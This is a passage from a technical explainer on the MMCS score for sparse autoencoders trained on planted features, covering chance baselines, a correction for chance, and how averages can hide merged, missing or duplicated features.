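The early users also knew one another. Sharkey supervised both Peigné's project and the work that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues later in 2023. Bricken, who had replicated the experiment at Anthropic, was the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. So some of the people who first applied sparse autoencoders to language models had already worked with the 2022 toy experiment. These connections may have helped the score spread faster.

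MMCS was also easier to interpret than a distance-based score. In a comment on the Conjecture report, a researcher at Anthropic wrote that their team had been using a similar score based on the distance between a true and a learned vector. Both scores choose the same best match for vectors of length one, and distance also works for vectors of different lengths. But the commenter liked that MMCS has an understandable scale from 0 to 1, which their own score lacked. For vectors of length one, a perfect match has a distance of 0 and a perpendicular one has a distance of 1.41, but these numbers change for vectors of other lengths.

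The score also works for dictionaries of different widths, which mattered because width was one of the main things researchers wanted to vary. The same few lines of code can score every dictionary in a heat map, from ones that are too small to ones with many times more latents than features. A one-to-one matching score would need an extra rule for unpaired latents or features.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge expected to look for a better score if they continued the project, partly because MMCS takes no account of redundant copies of a feature. They also worried that computing cosine similarities would take too much compute for large dictionaries, although for planted data it has taken little compared with training. Even so, their 2022 report is still a standard reference for the score. In 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina cited it for MMCS in *Sparse Transformer*, and Korznikov and colleagues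 followed it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when computing each feature's best match, though they reported the share of features recovered instead of the mean.

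## What would a dictionary that learned nothing score?

A dictionary of random directions gets an MMCS well above zero, because the score keeps only the best match for each planted feature, and the best of many random matches is usually positive. The average score of random directions, for a given width and dimension, is the chance baseline. For four latents in the plane, the baseline is 0.72, so the worked example's MMCS of 0.87 is only 0.15 above it.

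### One random direction

The cosine similarity t between a planted feature and a dictionary direction drawn at random, with all directions equally likely, is negative as often as positive, so it averages zero. To find its typical size, we can rotate the axes of the n-dimensional space so that the first one lies along the feature. Then t is the first entry of the random direction. The direction has length one, so the squares of its n entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average. So t² averages 1/n, and the typical size of t is about 1/√n, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

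The baseline depends on rare, unusually large cosines, so we need the whole distribution of t. In three dimensions, picture the feature as the north pole of a globe. The directions that have cosine t with it form a circle of latitude with radius √(1 − t²). In n dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere whose surface has n − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−2)/2). The globe's surface also slopes. A thin band between two values of t is therefore wider along the surface than the difference between them, by a factor of 1/√(1 − t²). Multiplying the two factors gives the density of t, apart from a constant:

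(1 − t²)^((n−3)/2).

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the same density with its constant, Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n−1)/2)). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial.

Because the exponent depends on the dimension, cosines are distributed differently in a plane than in a high-dimensional space. In two dimensions the exponent is −1/2, so cosines near 1 and −1 are the most common. In three dimensions it is 0, and all cosines are equally likely. In higher dimensions the cosines cluster around zero, and their distribution approaches a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Cai and colleagues found that the angles are already nearly normally distributed in five dimensions.

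### The best of many

In 100 dimensions, a random direction has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of having a cosine above 0.35 with a given feature. But in a dictionary of 3,200 random latents, there is a 41% chance that at least one has a cosine that high with the feature.

To calculate the baseline, let F(t) be the probability that a single random cosine is at most t. A feature's MCS is at most t only if all J cosines in its row are. The learned directions are independent, so this has probability F(t)^J. Averaging over this distribution gives the baseline:

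b = 1 − ∫ F(t)^J dt,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. In three dimensions F(t) = (1 + t)/2, and the formula reduces to (J − 1)/(J + 1). Five random latents would score 0.67 and a hundred would score 0.98. In most other dimensions, a computer has to evaluate the integral, which takes a few lines of code.

The baseline doesn't depend on the number or arrangement of planted features, because every fixed direction has the same expected MCS against a random dictionary. The number of features affects only how much the score varies between random dictionaries. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the MCS of a single feature has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The standard deviation of the mean over 3,200 features is below 0.001. An MMCS of 0.36 would therefore be more than ten standard deviations above the baseline of 0.347 even if the dictionary had learned almost nothing, so the size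 of the gap matters more than its statistical significance.

A rough rule gives a quick estimate. In high dimensions, the probability that a random cosine exceeds t falls off roughly as e^(−nt²/2), so a dictionary has about J·e^(−nt²/2) latents beyond t. The best match should lie near the value of t where this number drops to one, which is

t ≈ √(2 ln J / n).

The rule always comes out somewhat high, because the true probability of exceeding t is smaller than e^(−nt²/2). For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions it gives 0.40, but only about one feature in twenty has a random match that good. Cai and colleagues proved a related result that includes a correction. Among m random directions in a space of high enough dimension, the largest cosine c between any two satisfies

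n c² ≈ 4 ln m − ln ln m.

There are about m²/2 pairs, and 2 ln(m²/2) equals 4 ln m − 2 ln 2, so the first term is nearly the same as the rough rule. The second term lowers the estimate.

Statisticians call this effect spurious correlation. The correlation between two lists of numbers is their cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, so searching many unrelated variables for the strongest correlation is like searching a random dictionary for the best match. In an example from Cai and colleagues with 50 random directions in 30 dimensions, the largest correlation can reach about 0.6 by chance.

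### Dimension and width

The table gives the exact baseline for signed cosines in six settings, with the rough rule for comparison.

| Dimension n | Width J | Setting | Chance baseline | √(2 ln J / n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Toy model with five features in a plane | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 64 | 512 | Conjecture's 2023 update | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3,200 | Korznikov and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.40 |
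| 128 | 8,192 | One layer of a small language model | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 512 | Conjecture's 2022 experiment | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 4,096 | The same, eight times as wide | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Dimension affects the baseline much more than width does. Going from 64 to 256 dimensions with 512 latents roughly halves the baseline, because n appears in the rule as 1/√n. The width J appears only inside a logarithm, so making the dictionary eight times as wide in 256 dimensions adds just 0.03. Under the rule, doubling the baseline by width alone would require raising J to its fourth power, from 512 latents to 69 billion.

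MMCS therefore has quite different scales in Conjecture's two experiments. A pale patch on the later heat map needs a higher MMCS than one on the earlier map to count as evidence of learning.

Taking absolute cosines lets each latent match with either its own direction or the opposite one, so the baseline becomes almost exactly that of a dictionary with twice as many latents. In the setting of Korznikov and colleagues, it would rise from 0.35 to 0.36. The latent-averaged score takes each maximum over the G features instead of the J latents, so G replaces J in its baseline formula. With 4,096 latents and 512 features in 256 dimensions, random directions have an MMCS of 0.22 but a latent-averaged score of 0.19.

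Scores that count recovered features also have a chance level, which is negligible in some experiments and large in others. Korznikov and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.8, and the probability that any of 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions comes that close to a given feature is below 10⁻¹⁹. Even the three features their BatchTopK autoencoder recovered are therefore far more than chance would produce.

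Bal's experiment is different, because it had 128 latents in only 8 dimensions. A random direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature with probability 0.00094. The probability that at least one of 128 random directions does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00094)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.11.

A random dictionary would recover about 11% of the features. Bal's autoencoders with 13 active latents also recovered 11% on average, so by this measure they did no better than chance. MMCS would have been misleading in the same experiment, because a random dictionary would score about 0.83 with absolute cosines.

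### A published formula and its shortcut

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive the same distribution in an appendix to *SynthSAEBench*, where they use it to predict the average absolute cosine between a true feature and its nearest neighbour among the other true features. If the N features are random directions, this average is the chance baseline with absolute cosines and N − 1 draws.

Their formula uses the squared cosine, which follows a standard distribution called the beta distribution, with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. If F_n is its cumulative probability, the largest absolute cosine is at most x with probability

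[F_n(x²)]^(N−1).

This is the F(t)^J of the earlier derivation, adapted to absolute cosines. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, a program can integrate it without simulating any random vectors. For their benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the result is 0.148, which agrees with the 0.15 they report.

The appendix also prints a shortcut, √(ln N / n), which is missing a factor of 2 under the root. It gives 0.11 for the benchmark, but the exact formula implies that a typical feature has about 29 others closer to it than that, so 0.11 can't be the cosine of its nearest neighbour. The corrected version, √(2 ln N / n), gives 0.16, slightly above the exact value as usual. The error doesn't affect the reported 0.15, but anyone who used the printed shortcut as a chance baseline would set it about a quarter too low.

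Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about the broader pattern. They compare their benchmark with a billion features in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of the activations in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The exact formula gives an overlap of 0.14 for that case. This is slightly lower than in the benchmark, despite sixty thousand times as many features, because the space has about two and a half times as many dimensions.

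### Learned dictionaries with matches at chance level

The chance baseline explains a puzzling result from the first experiments on language models. In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs compared dictionaries of different widths and found that the MCS values formed two peaks. Some learned directions in the smaller dictionary had a nearly exact match in the larger one, with an MCS near 1, while most of the rest had an MCS near 0.3. Without the baseline, a value of 0.3 might suggest that the two dictionaries contained loosely related versions of the same feature.

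Robert Huben tested whether the low peak could instead be pure chance. The dictionaries had between 256 and 8,192 latents and were trained from different random starts on a 128-dimensional layer of a small language model. Huben took the MCS of every direction in a smaller dictionary against the largest one and kept the values below 0.5. He then did the same with pairs of dictionaries filled with normally distributed random numbers. The two histograms looked almost identical for smaller dictionaries of several widths. The exact baseline for 8,192 latents in 128 dimensions is 0.33, which is close to the observed peak.

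Huben measured the similarity with the earth mover's distance, which is based on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one histogram into another. The distance between the learned and random values was a little larger than the distance between random sets, but less than twice as large. Doubling the width of the random dictionary to 16,384 produced a much larger distance, even though it raises the baseline by only about 0.014, so the comparison was sensitive enough to detect a small departure from chance.

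The match with random directions shows that the larger dictionary contained nothing related to these latents, but not why. Huben listed three possible reasons: the latents could be dead, fitting noise, or representing real features that the larger dictionary had missed. With planted data, the last possibility doesn't arise, because one of the two lists contains the true features. A planted feature whose MCS is at chance level has no counterpart in the dictionary that cosine similarity can detect.

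The same cosine can be further above chance in a space with more dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. It describes a latent in the larger dictionary with no single close match in the smaller one, where the nearest directions have cosines of about 0.3 with it. The chance baseline here is only 0.11, and 0.3 is more than eight times the typical random cosine of 1/√768, so the latent's nearest neighbours are not random directions.

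### Scores calibrated against chance

Three years after Huben's test, Liu (2026) made the random baseline part of the score in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Liu trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting values, or seeds, and used MMCS to measure how similar the resulting dictionaries were, with one learned dictionary taking the place of the planted features. Liu calculated the baseline from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines, which matched simulated baselines to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

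For dictionaries trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a small network that learned arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by about the 20th pass through the data. At that stage, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their MMCS was near 0.3, which might have looked like partial agreement without the random baseline. It kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline.

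*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same pattern when training time is limited. Reconstruction could appear finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of its random level. The paper gives each similarity score its own random baseline, which is necessary because random directions score differently on each. For example, one-to-one matching can't count the same latent for two features, so random directions score lower on it than on MMCS.

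Reconstruction can improve before the directions do. Korznikov and colleagues followed an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B and found that its explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. Most of its decoder vectors had barely moved from their random starting directions, so an encoder can apparently learn to combine almost random directions into a fairly good reconstruction.

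Liu also applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations, and obtained scores of 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training. These higher ratios don't mean that the dictionaries agreed better than those for the arithmetic network. A perfect MMCS of 1 gives a ratio of 1/b, so a lower baseline b allows a higher ratio. Liu's figures for the arithmetic network imply a baseline of 0.73/2.44 = 0.30 and a maximum ratio of about 3.3. A dictionary with 4,096 latents in 1,024 dimensions has a baseline of 0.11, so its ratio could reach about 9. Ratios are therefore useful for following one autoencoder through training but misleading for comparing spaces of different dimensions.

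### Correcting the score

A better way to compare experiments is to rescale MMCS so that chance becomes 0 and perfect recovery stays at 1:

corrected score = (MMCS − b) / (1 − b).

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which statisticians use to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. It also has a simple interpretation in one case. Suppose the dictionary contains a share p of the planted features exactly and has only chance matches for the others. Then

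MMCS = p + (1 − p)b,

and solving for p gives the corrected score. With b = 0.35, a dictionary that has learned a quarter of the features has an MMCS of 0.51 and a corrected score of 0.25.

The correction lowers the score in the plane example from 0.87 to 0.52 and Liu's score from 0.73 to 0.61. For Pythia-410M, a ratio of 4.5 and a width of 4,096 would imply an MMCS of 0.51 and a corrected score of 0.45. The arithmetic network therefore has a higher corrected score than Pythia-410M, despite its lower ratio.

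The correction changes low and middling scores most. With a baseline of 0.35, an MMCS of 0.40 becomes 0.08 and 0.60 becomes 0.38, while 0.95 becomes 0.92. The correction can also change a comparison between two experiments. With 512 latents, an MMCS of 0.50 becomes 0.21 in 64 dimensions but 0.38 in 256. Conclusions based on scores above 0.95, such as Peigné's training times, hardly depend on the correction.

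The corrected score is still an average, so a score of 0.25 could mean that the dictionary has found a quarter of the features, or that it has slightly better than random matches for all of them. The score can also be negative. If a dictionary's latents are crowded into one part of the space, they cover the rest less well than random directions would, and its MMCS can fall below the baseline.

Researchers who don't want to calculate b can simulate it. They draw J vectors with normally distributed entries, scale them to length one and run the usual scoring code on them. Scoring the autoencoder before training gives the same answer if its decoder starts from independent random directions. The simulation uses the same conventions as the real score, such as signed or absolute cosines. Those conventions can matter when a paper reports only a ratio. Liu's implied baseline of 0.30 in 128 dimensions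 fits a dictionary of about 2,000 latents with signed cosines, or about 1,000 with absolute ones.

### When random directions are too easy to beat

The calculation assumes that a dictionary that has learned nothing has uniformly random directions. But an autoencoder can learn which part of the space its data occupy without learning any of the features. If the features lie in a small part of the space, learning that part is enough to raise the autoencoder's MMCS.

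Suppose all the planted features lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space. Every data point is a sum of features, so the data lie in the subspace too, and nothing in training pushes active latents out of it. If the autoencoder has 4,096 latents and their directions are random within the subspace, its MMCS will be 0.44. That is almost four times the ordinary baseline for 1,024 dimensions, which is 0.11, and gives a corrected score of 0.36. The right baseline is the one for 64 dimensions, which is also 0.44, and by that standard the autoencoder has learned no individual features.

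Real activations may contain regions like this. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares autoencoders trained from different seeds and finds that many latents don't reappear individually but concentrate in lower-dimensional subspaces that do. The paper reproduces the effect with planted features confined to such a subspace, where different seeds found the subspace but not the same directions within it. Liu's ratios for Pythia-410M could partly reflect a shared subspace, because a baseline for all 1,024 dimensions cannot distinguish that from shared features.

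A poor choice of planted directions can have a similar effect. If an experimenter draws the entries of each feature uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of from a normal distribution, all the entries are positive, so the features point in similar directions. In high dimensions, their cosines with one another are about 0.75, and each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction whose entries are all equal. A dictionary with only that one direction would have an MMCS of about 0.87, compared with the ordinary single-latent baseline of 0.

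Cai and colleagues' test for unevenly spread directions uses the smallest angle between any two directions in a set. If that angle is smaller than chance would allow, the directions are probably not spread evenly. In simulations with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the test detected the unevenness in 20% of trials in two dimensions and 91% in five. The experimenter can run it on the planted features before training.

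For uneven data, a fairer baseline draws random directions that follow the data's spread. Korznikov and colleagues built such dictionaries for language models by estimating the covariance of the activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and drawing normally distributed vectors with the same covariance. They then froze these vectors as an autoencoder's decoder and trained only the other parameters. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder with such a decoder reached an explained variance of 0.57, compared with 0.43 when the frozen directions were spread evenly. These figures measure reconstruction, not MMCS, but they show that a random dictionary can benefit from the overall shape of the data.

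Planted data often need no such adjustment. Korznikov and colleagues drew their planted features uniformly from all directions, so a dictionary that has learned nothing about them does not score higher on average by concentrating its vectors in one region. The baseline of 0.35 is therefore appropriate for that experiment.

A second kind of frozen dictionary in the same paper is less suitable as a baseline for MMCS, because it can stay close to its random start and still learn enough to score far above chance. Korznikov and colleagues let each decoder vector move during training but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They calculated that the probability that any latent could reach a given feature exactly was below 10⁻³¹⁵, but partial matches are much easier. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any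 direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. On Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the chance baseline is about 0.09. A latent that starts with that cosine to its nearest feature and moves as far towards it as the constraint allows would reach a cosine of 0.67.

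## What can the average hide?

An MMCS of 0.70 can come from a dictionary that contains most of the planted features exactly, or from one that contains none of them. Three possible dictionaries of 512 latents illustrate this in Conjecture's 2022 setting, which has 512 features in 256 dimensions.

A merged dictionary has one latent for each of 256 pairs of features, pointing along the pair's sum. Two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sum lies about 45 degrees from each, and every feature has an MCS of about 0.71. The other 256 latents can point anywhere.

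A partial dictionary contains exact copies of 323 of the features (63%) and random directions in place of the rest. The 189 missing features still get the chance value of 0.19, so the average is 0.70.

In a tilted dictionary, every feature has its own latent, but each latent is rotated 45 degrees away from its feature in a random direction, so every MCS is again about 0.71.

| Dictionary | MCS values | MMCS | Exact matches | A matching latent resembles |
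|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | All about 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | Two features, at 0.71 each |
| Partial | 323 at 1, 189 near 0.19 | 0.70 | 323 | One feature, at 1 |
| Tilted | All about 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | One feature, at 0.71 |

Correcting for chance doesn't separate the three dictionaries, because they all have a corrected score of about 0.63. A histogram of the MCS values would identify the partial dictionary, but it would not distinguish the merged dictionary from the tilted one, because those two have the same values. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check the columns of the cosine table, where a merged latent has two large entries instead of one.

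MMCS can even favour merging over exact recovery. Sharkey and colleagues expected a dictionary with too few latents to learn either combinations of features or only the most common ones. A dictionary with 256 latents for the 512 features scores 0.71 if it merges them all in pairs, but only 0.59 if it learns half of them exactly and misses the rest, even though only the second dictionary would let anyone study individual features separately. Merging two features loses 0.29 on each, while learning one exactly and missing the other loses about 0.82 on the missed one. Averaging the squared cosines would remove the advantage, giving 0.50 for the merged dictionary and 0.52 for the exact half.

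### A request for the histogram

As soon as the 2022 report came out, a reader who had discussed it with colleagues asked in the comments for the distribution of MCS values behind the heat maps. They mainly wanted it for middling scores, where they couldn't tell whether the dictionary represented every feature to some extent, or some features well and others not at all. Lee Sharkey agreed that this would be interesting and said Trenton Bricken had some ideas for scores that would capture the difference better. According to the report, a better score might become especially important for data whose features differ more in frequency or are more strongly correlated.

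In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs compared dictionaries trained on a language model and found two-peaked histograms, with some latents matching well and others not at all. In *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023), Huben counted the latents in each peak. More than 90% of the latents in a dictionary of 256 had a close match in the largest dictionary, but fewer than 25% did in a dictionary of 4,096. If a quarter of the values are near 1 and the rest are near the chance level of 0.33, the average is 0.50, though hardly any latents have a value near that. The average also hid an increase in the number of latents with a close match. That number rose as the dictionaries grew, but the number without one rose faster, so the average fell.

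Planted data can produce the opposite pattern, with mediocre matches for nearly every feature. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, and an average input contained between four and eight of them. Some features could appear only with a "parent" feature, which theory predicts will cause merging. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty, 20 at each of ten combinations of settings.

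All 200 autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features at a cosine of 0.95. The median MCS ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the settings, compared with a chance baseline of about 0.35. Doubling the number of updates at the settings with the best median only raised that median from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 autoencoders were trained on small random batches instead of the whole dataset at every step. None of them recovered the full set either, although a third had too few latents to do so.

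These dictionaries resemble the tilted one more than the merged one, because no latent in any of the 3,500 autoencoders met Plascencia's definition of a merge. But that definition requires a latent to lie very close to a combination of exactly two features, so a mixture of three or more would usually not count.

Plascencia's results also include a real pair of dictionaries with similar medians but different contents. On the same data and at the same width, a penalty weight of 0.001 gave a median MCS of 0.572 and an average of 15 features above 0.90. A weight of 0.01 gave a higher median, 0.584, but no features above 0.90. These are medians, not means, but anyone choosing a penalty by the median alone would have picked the dictionary with no good matches.

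### A sum resembles its parts

Merging produces respectable scores because the sum of a few vectors points partly towards each of them. If k perpendicular features have equal strength, their sum has a cosine of 1/√k with each. This is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.45 for five. With unequal strengths, the cosine between the sum x and feature j is

cos(x, fⱼ) = cⱼ / √(Σᵢ cᵢ²),

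where the sum runs over the features that are present. An input with strengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a cosine of 0.90 with its strongest feature and 0.30 with the other two.

Every data point is such a sum, so a dictionary made of raw data points should score well before any training. In Peigné's initialisation experiments, a random sample of the data had an MMCS of about 0.60 to 0.65. Orthogonal initialisation started below 0.30, consistent with chance baselines of 0.25 to 0.28 in 128 dimensions.

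A dictionary of data points can score above 0.60 even when a typical input contains about five features, as in Conjecture's data, because MMCS takes the best match for each feature. A typical match would be only about 1/√5, or 0.45. But if the dictionary has as many data points as there are features, each feature appears in about five of them, and the best match is one where that feature happens to be strong and the others are few or weak. For equally common features with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score is about 0.6. Peigné's features were not equally common, so the agreement is only approximate.

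Nearly all of the sampled data points are mixtures, yet after correction for chance they score about 0.5, halfway to perfect recovery. A trained autoencoder with an MMCS of 0.6 on similar data may therefore have only copied typical inputs.

### Training that rewards merging

Training can lead an autoencoder to merged latents even when it doesn't start with them. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). They used four features in two sets, which can be pictured as two colours and two shapes. Each input had exactly one feature from each set, such as a green circle, and all four combinations were equally likely. They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions. It stored the colours as opposite directions along one axis and the shapes as opposite directions along the perpendicular axis,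 so the combinations lay on the diagonals, 45 degrees from the features.

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations, with five runs for each choice of settings. When the colour and shape in an input always had equal strength, only one of the first five autoencoders found any true feature. They varied the learning rate and the penalty weight a hundredfold each, and only one combination of settings gave a mostly correct dictionary. When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

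The post doesn't report MMCS, but four latents on the diagonals would score 0.71. Four random directions in the plane average 0.72, so complete merging scores slightly worse than chance. In 256 dimensions, the same merging also scores 0.71, but the chance baseline is only 0.19, so it looks like substantial progress. Comparing the score with chance therefore reveals merged latents only when the space has very few dimensions.

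Readers of the post questioned whether the autoencoders had failed. The autoencoders were trained only on activations, and one reader argued that these contained no information about the axes the researchers had in mind. Another pointed out that the data favoured the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, every data point lies on a diagonal, so one latent can represent it with less total activity than two. The reply was that researchers use sparse autoencoders to find a network's true features, so learning different ones is a failure for that purpose even if the data favour them.

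The objection is strong for the original data but weaker for a variant in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. Those inputs lie exactly on the true axes, so the data carry information about those axes. The autoencoders found true features more often in this variant, but no choice of learning rate or penalty made them do so reliably. One reader suspected that such small autoencoders were getting stuck, since many had failed to find the solution with the lowest training loss.

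Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing high cosine similarity between learned directions. This didn't help, because the diagonals are as perpendicular to one another as the true axes are. At worst, some latents collapsed onto the same direction.

The experiment is an extreme case because it has as many combinations as features. With N colours and N shapes there are 2N features but N² combinations, so as N grows, each combination becomes rarer relative to the features in it. The researchers expected autoencoders to find the true features when N is large. One reader commented that Conjecture's much larger experiment had succeeded. The reply was that a few strongly correlated features might still merge in a large dataset, and that most of the measures in that work were averages over all features. If two of 512 features merged and the autoencoder learned the other 510 exactly, MMCS would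 be 0.999.

An unsuitable limit on the number of active latents can also cause merging, even when features don't come in fixed combinations. In a larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 present per input. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all the features, but one limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features together. Its mean squared error was 2.73. The researchers then built an autoencoder from the true directions, with the same limit. Its error was higher, at 4.88, so the training loss favoured the wrong dictionary.

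Setting the limit too high, at 18 active latents, made some latents mixtures but left many correct, whereas setting it too low, at 5, affected every latent. A middling MMCS could come from either mistake, even though the first autoencoder needs fewer active latents and the second needs more.

### Room for missing features

High scores are less ambiguous, but they can still hide features that the dictionary misses completely. With 512 features in 256 dimensions, a missed feature's maximum cosine similarity falls to the chance level of 0.19, which lowers MMCS by 0.81/512, or about 0.0016. If the other matches are exact, six features can be missing at a score of 0.99. That number rises to 14 for Peigné's largest set, which has 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, and to about 49 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

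The missing features are likely to be the rare ones. Leaving out a feature increases the reconstruction error only on inputs that contain it, so the pressure to learn it is roughly proportional to its frequency. This fits Peigné's explanation that the final rise in the score towards 0.99 depends on rare features, although those experiments didn't identify which features were still missing.

Korznikov and colleagues did look at individual features in their experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, counting a feature as recovered if its MCS was above 0.8. Features occurred independently, and their strengths when present followed a log-normal distribution with a median of 1. Besides TopK and BatchTopK, the researchers tested JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero below its own learned threshold, and Matryoshka, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the data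 on their own.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three methods explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves training less room to settle on alternative solutions.

Neither a count like this nor the average determines the other. With only three features above 0.8, BatchTopK's MMCS could be anywhere from about the chance level of 0.35 to almost 0.80. TopK's must be at least about 0.80. In principle, the two designs could have nearly the same MMCS despite recovering 0.1% and 99.9% of the features, if most of BatchTopK's values were just below the cut-off and most of TopK's were just above it.

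The cut-off doesn't completely rule out merging either. Shi and colleagues note that the count doesn't require each feature to have a different latent. A latent midway between two features whose cosine similarity is c has a cosine similarity of √((1 + c)/2) with each, which reaches 0.8 when c is 0.28. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 with about seven others, so one merged latent could count as recovering two features.

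In a second version of the data, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to about 3 inputs per million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were from the frequent end of the range. Matryoshka did slightly better than the others on features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

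The frequencies help explain how such incomplete dictionaries could all reproduce about 71% of the variation in the data. The most common 7–9% of the features account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences in the inputs, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. MMCS gives every feature equal weight. If TopK had learned the most common 43% exactly and matched the rest only by chance, its MMCS would be 0.63. Weighting each feature by its frequency would raise the score to 0.99, even though more than half of the features would still be missing. Equal weighting is better for finding out how many features an autoencoder has learned, but neither average shows which ones are missing.

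TopK's lead may not extend to real networks. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, versions with frozen random parts performed almost as well as fully trained ones, as they had for the other designs. They concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple synthetic data. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the comparison used measures such as reconstruction and interpretability, which they argue cannot establish whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

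They also ran the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, whose features are correlated, and reported MMCS there instead of a count. With 20 active latents, Matryoshka scored 0.309, BatchTopK 0.322, JumpReLU 0.441 and TopK 0.644. With 100, the scores rose to 0.375, 0.489, 0.499 and 0.825, in the same order. TopK is clearly ahead, but we can't tell from the averages what it learned. A dictionary could score about 0.644 if it contained just under 60% of the features exactly and matched the rest by chance, or if every feature were 50 degrees from its nearest latent.

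## Do duplicated latents raise the score?

Adding an exact copy of a latent doesn't change MMCS. The copy's column in the table of cosines repeats an existing column, so the largest entry in every row stays the same. In the worked example, a fifth latent with decoder vector (8, 6) would have the same direction as latent 2, (0.8, 0.6). It would add the entries 0.80, 0.60 and −0.96, and MMCS would still be 0.87. Adding an imperfect copy can raise the score, because it may match a feature more closely than any existing latent does. Copies of either kind can also lower the score by taking up latents that could have represented other features.

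### Exact copies

Exact copies don't lower the score when the dictionary has more latents than there are planted features and still contains every feature. In Conjecture's 2022 setting, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could contain each of the 512 planted features eight times. Its MMCS would be 1, the same as for a dictionary with each feature once, although 3,584 of its latents would be redundant. A researcher who interpreted the latents one at a time would do eight times the necessary work and couldn't tell this from the score.

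Copies do affect the correction for chance. If a dictionary of 4,096 latents contains eight copies of each random direction, a feature has only 512 distinct directions to match. The chance baseline is then 0.19 instead of 0.22, so a correction based on all 4,096 latents subtracts slightly too much.

When width is scarce, a copy takes up a latent that could have learned a missing feature. Suppose a dictionary has 512 latents for the 512 features, but 100 are copies. It contains 412 features exactly and has only chance matches for the other 100, so MMCS is 0.84. Deleting the copies would leave the score at 0.84, so the loss comes entirely from the missing features. On the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, the best score without copies or mixtures is about 0.36. If the dictionary instead learned half as many features, each twice, the score would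 be about 0.26.

A narrow dictionary gains little from duplicate latents for a simple planted feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model training as choosing how many latents to assign to each feature. If a feature is a single direction with a fixed strength of 1, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further, so the best dictionary uses it for the next most common feature.

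The result changes when a feature occupies several dimensions, for example when its values lie on a circle. Adding latents can then keep reducing the loss because each one covers a smaller arc, and their directions crowd together. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, most of a dictionary's 100 million latents went to a single very common feature of this kind, and the dictionary represented only 3 million features. The problem may be less severe in practice. When they also let the strength of such features vary, small trained autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension.

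Exact copies can also respond to different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a feature whose inputs are split among several latents with the same decoder direction. With four equal shares, each latent's similarity to the whole feature is 0.50 on their measure of activity, and with sixteen it is 0.25. MMCS is 1 in both cases.

### The best of several imperfect copies

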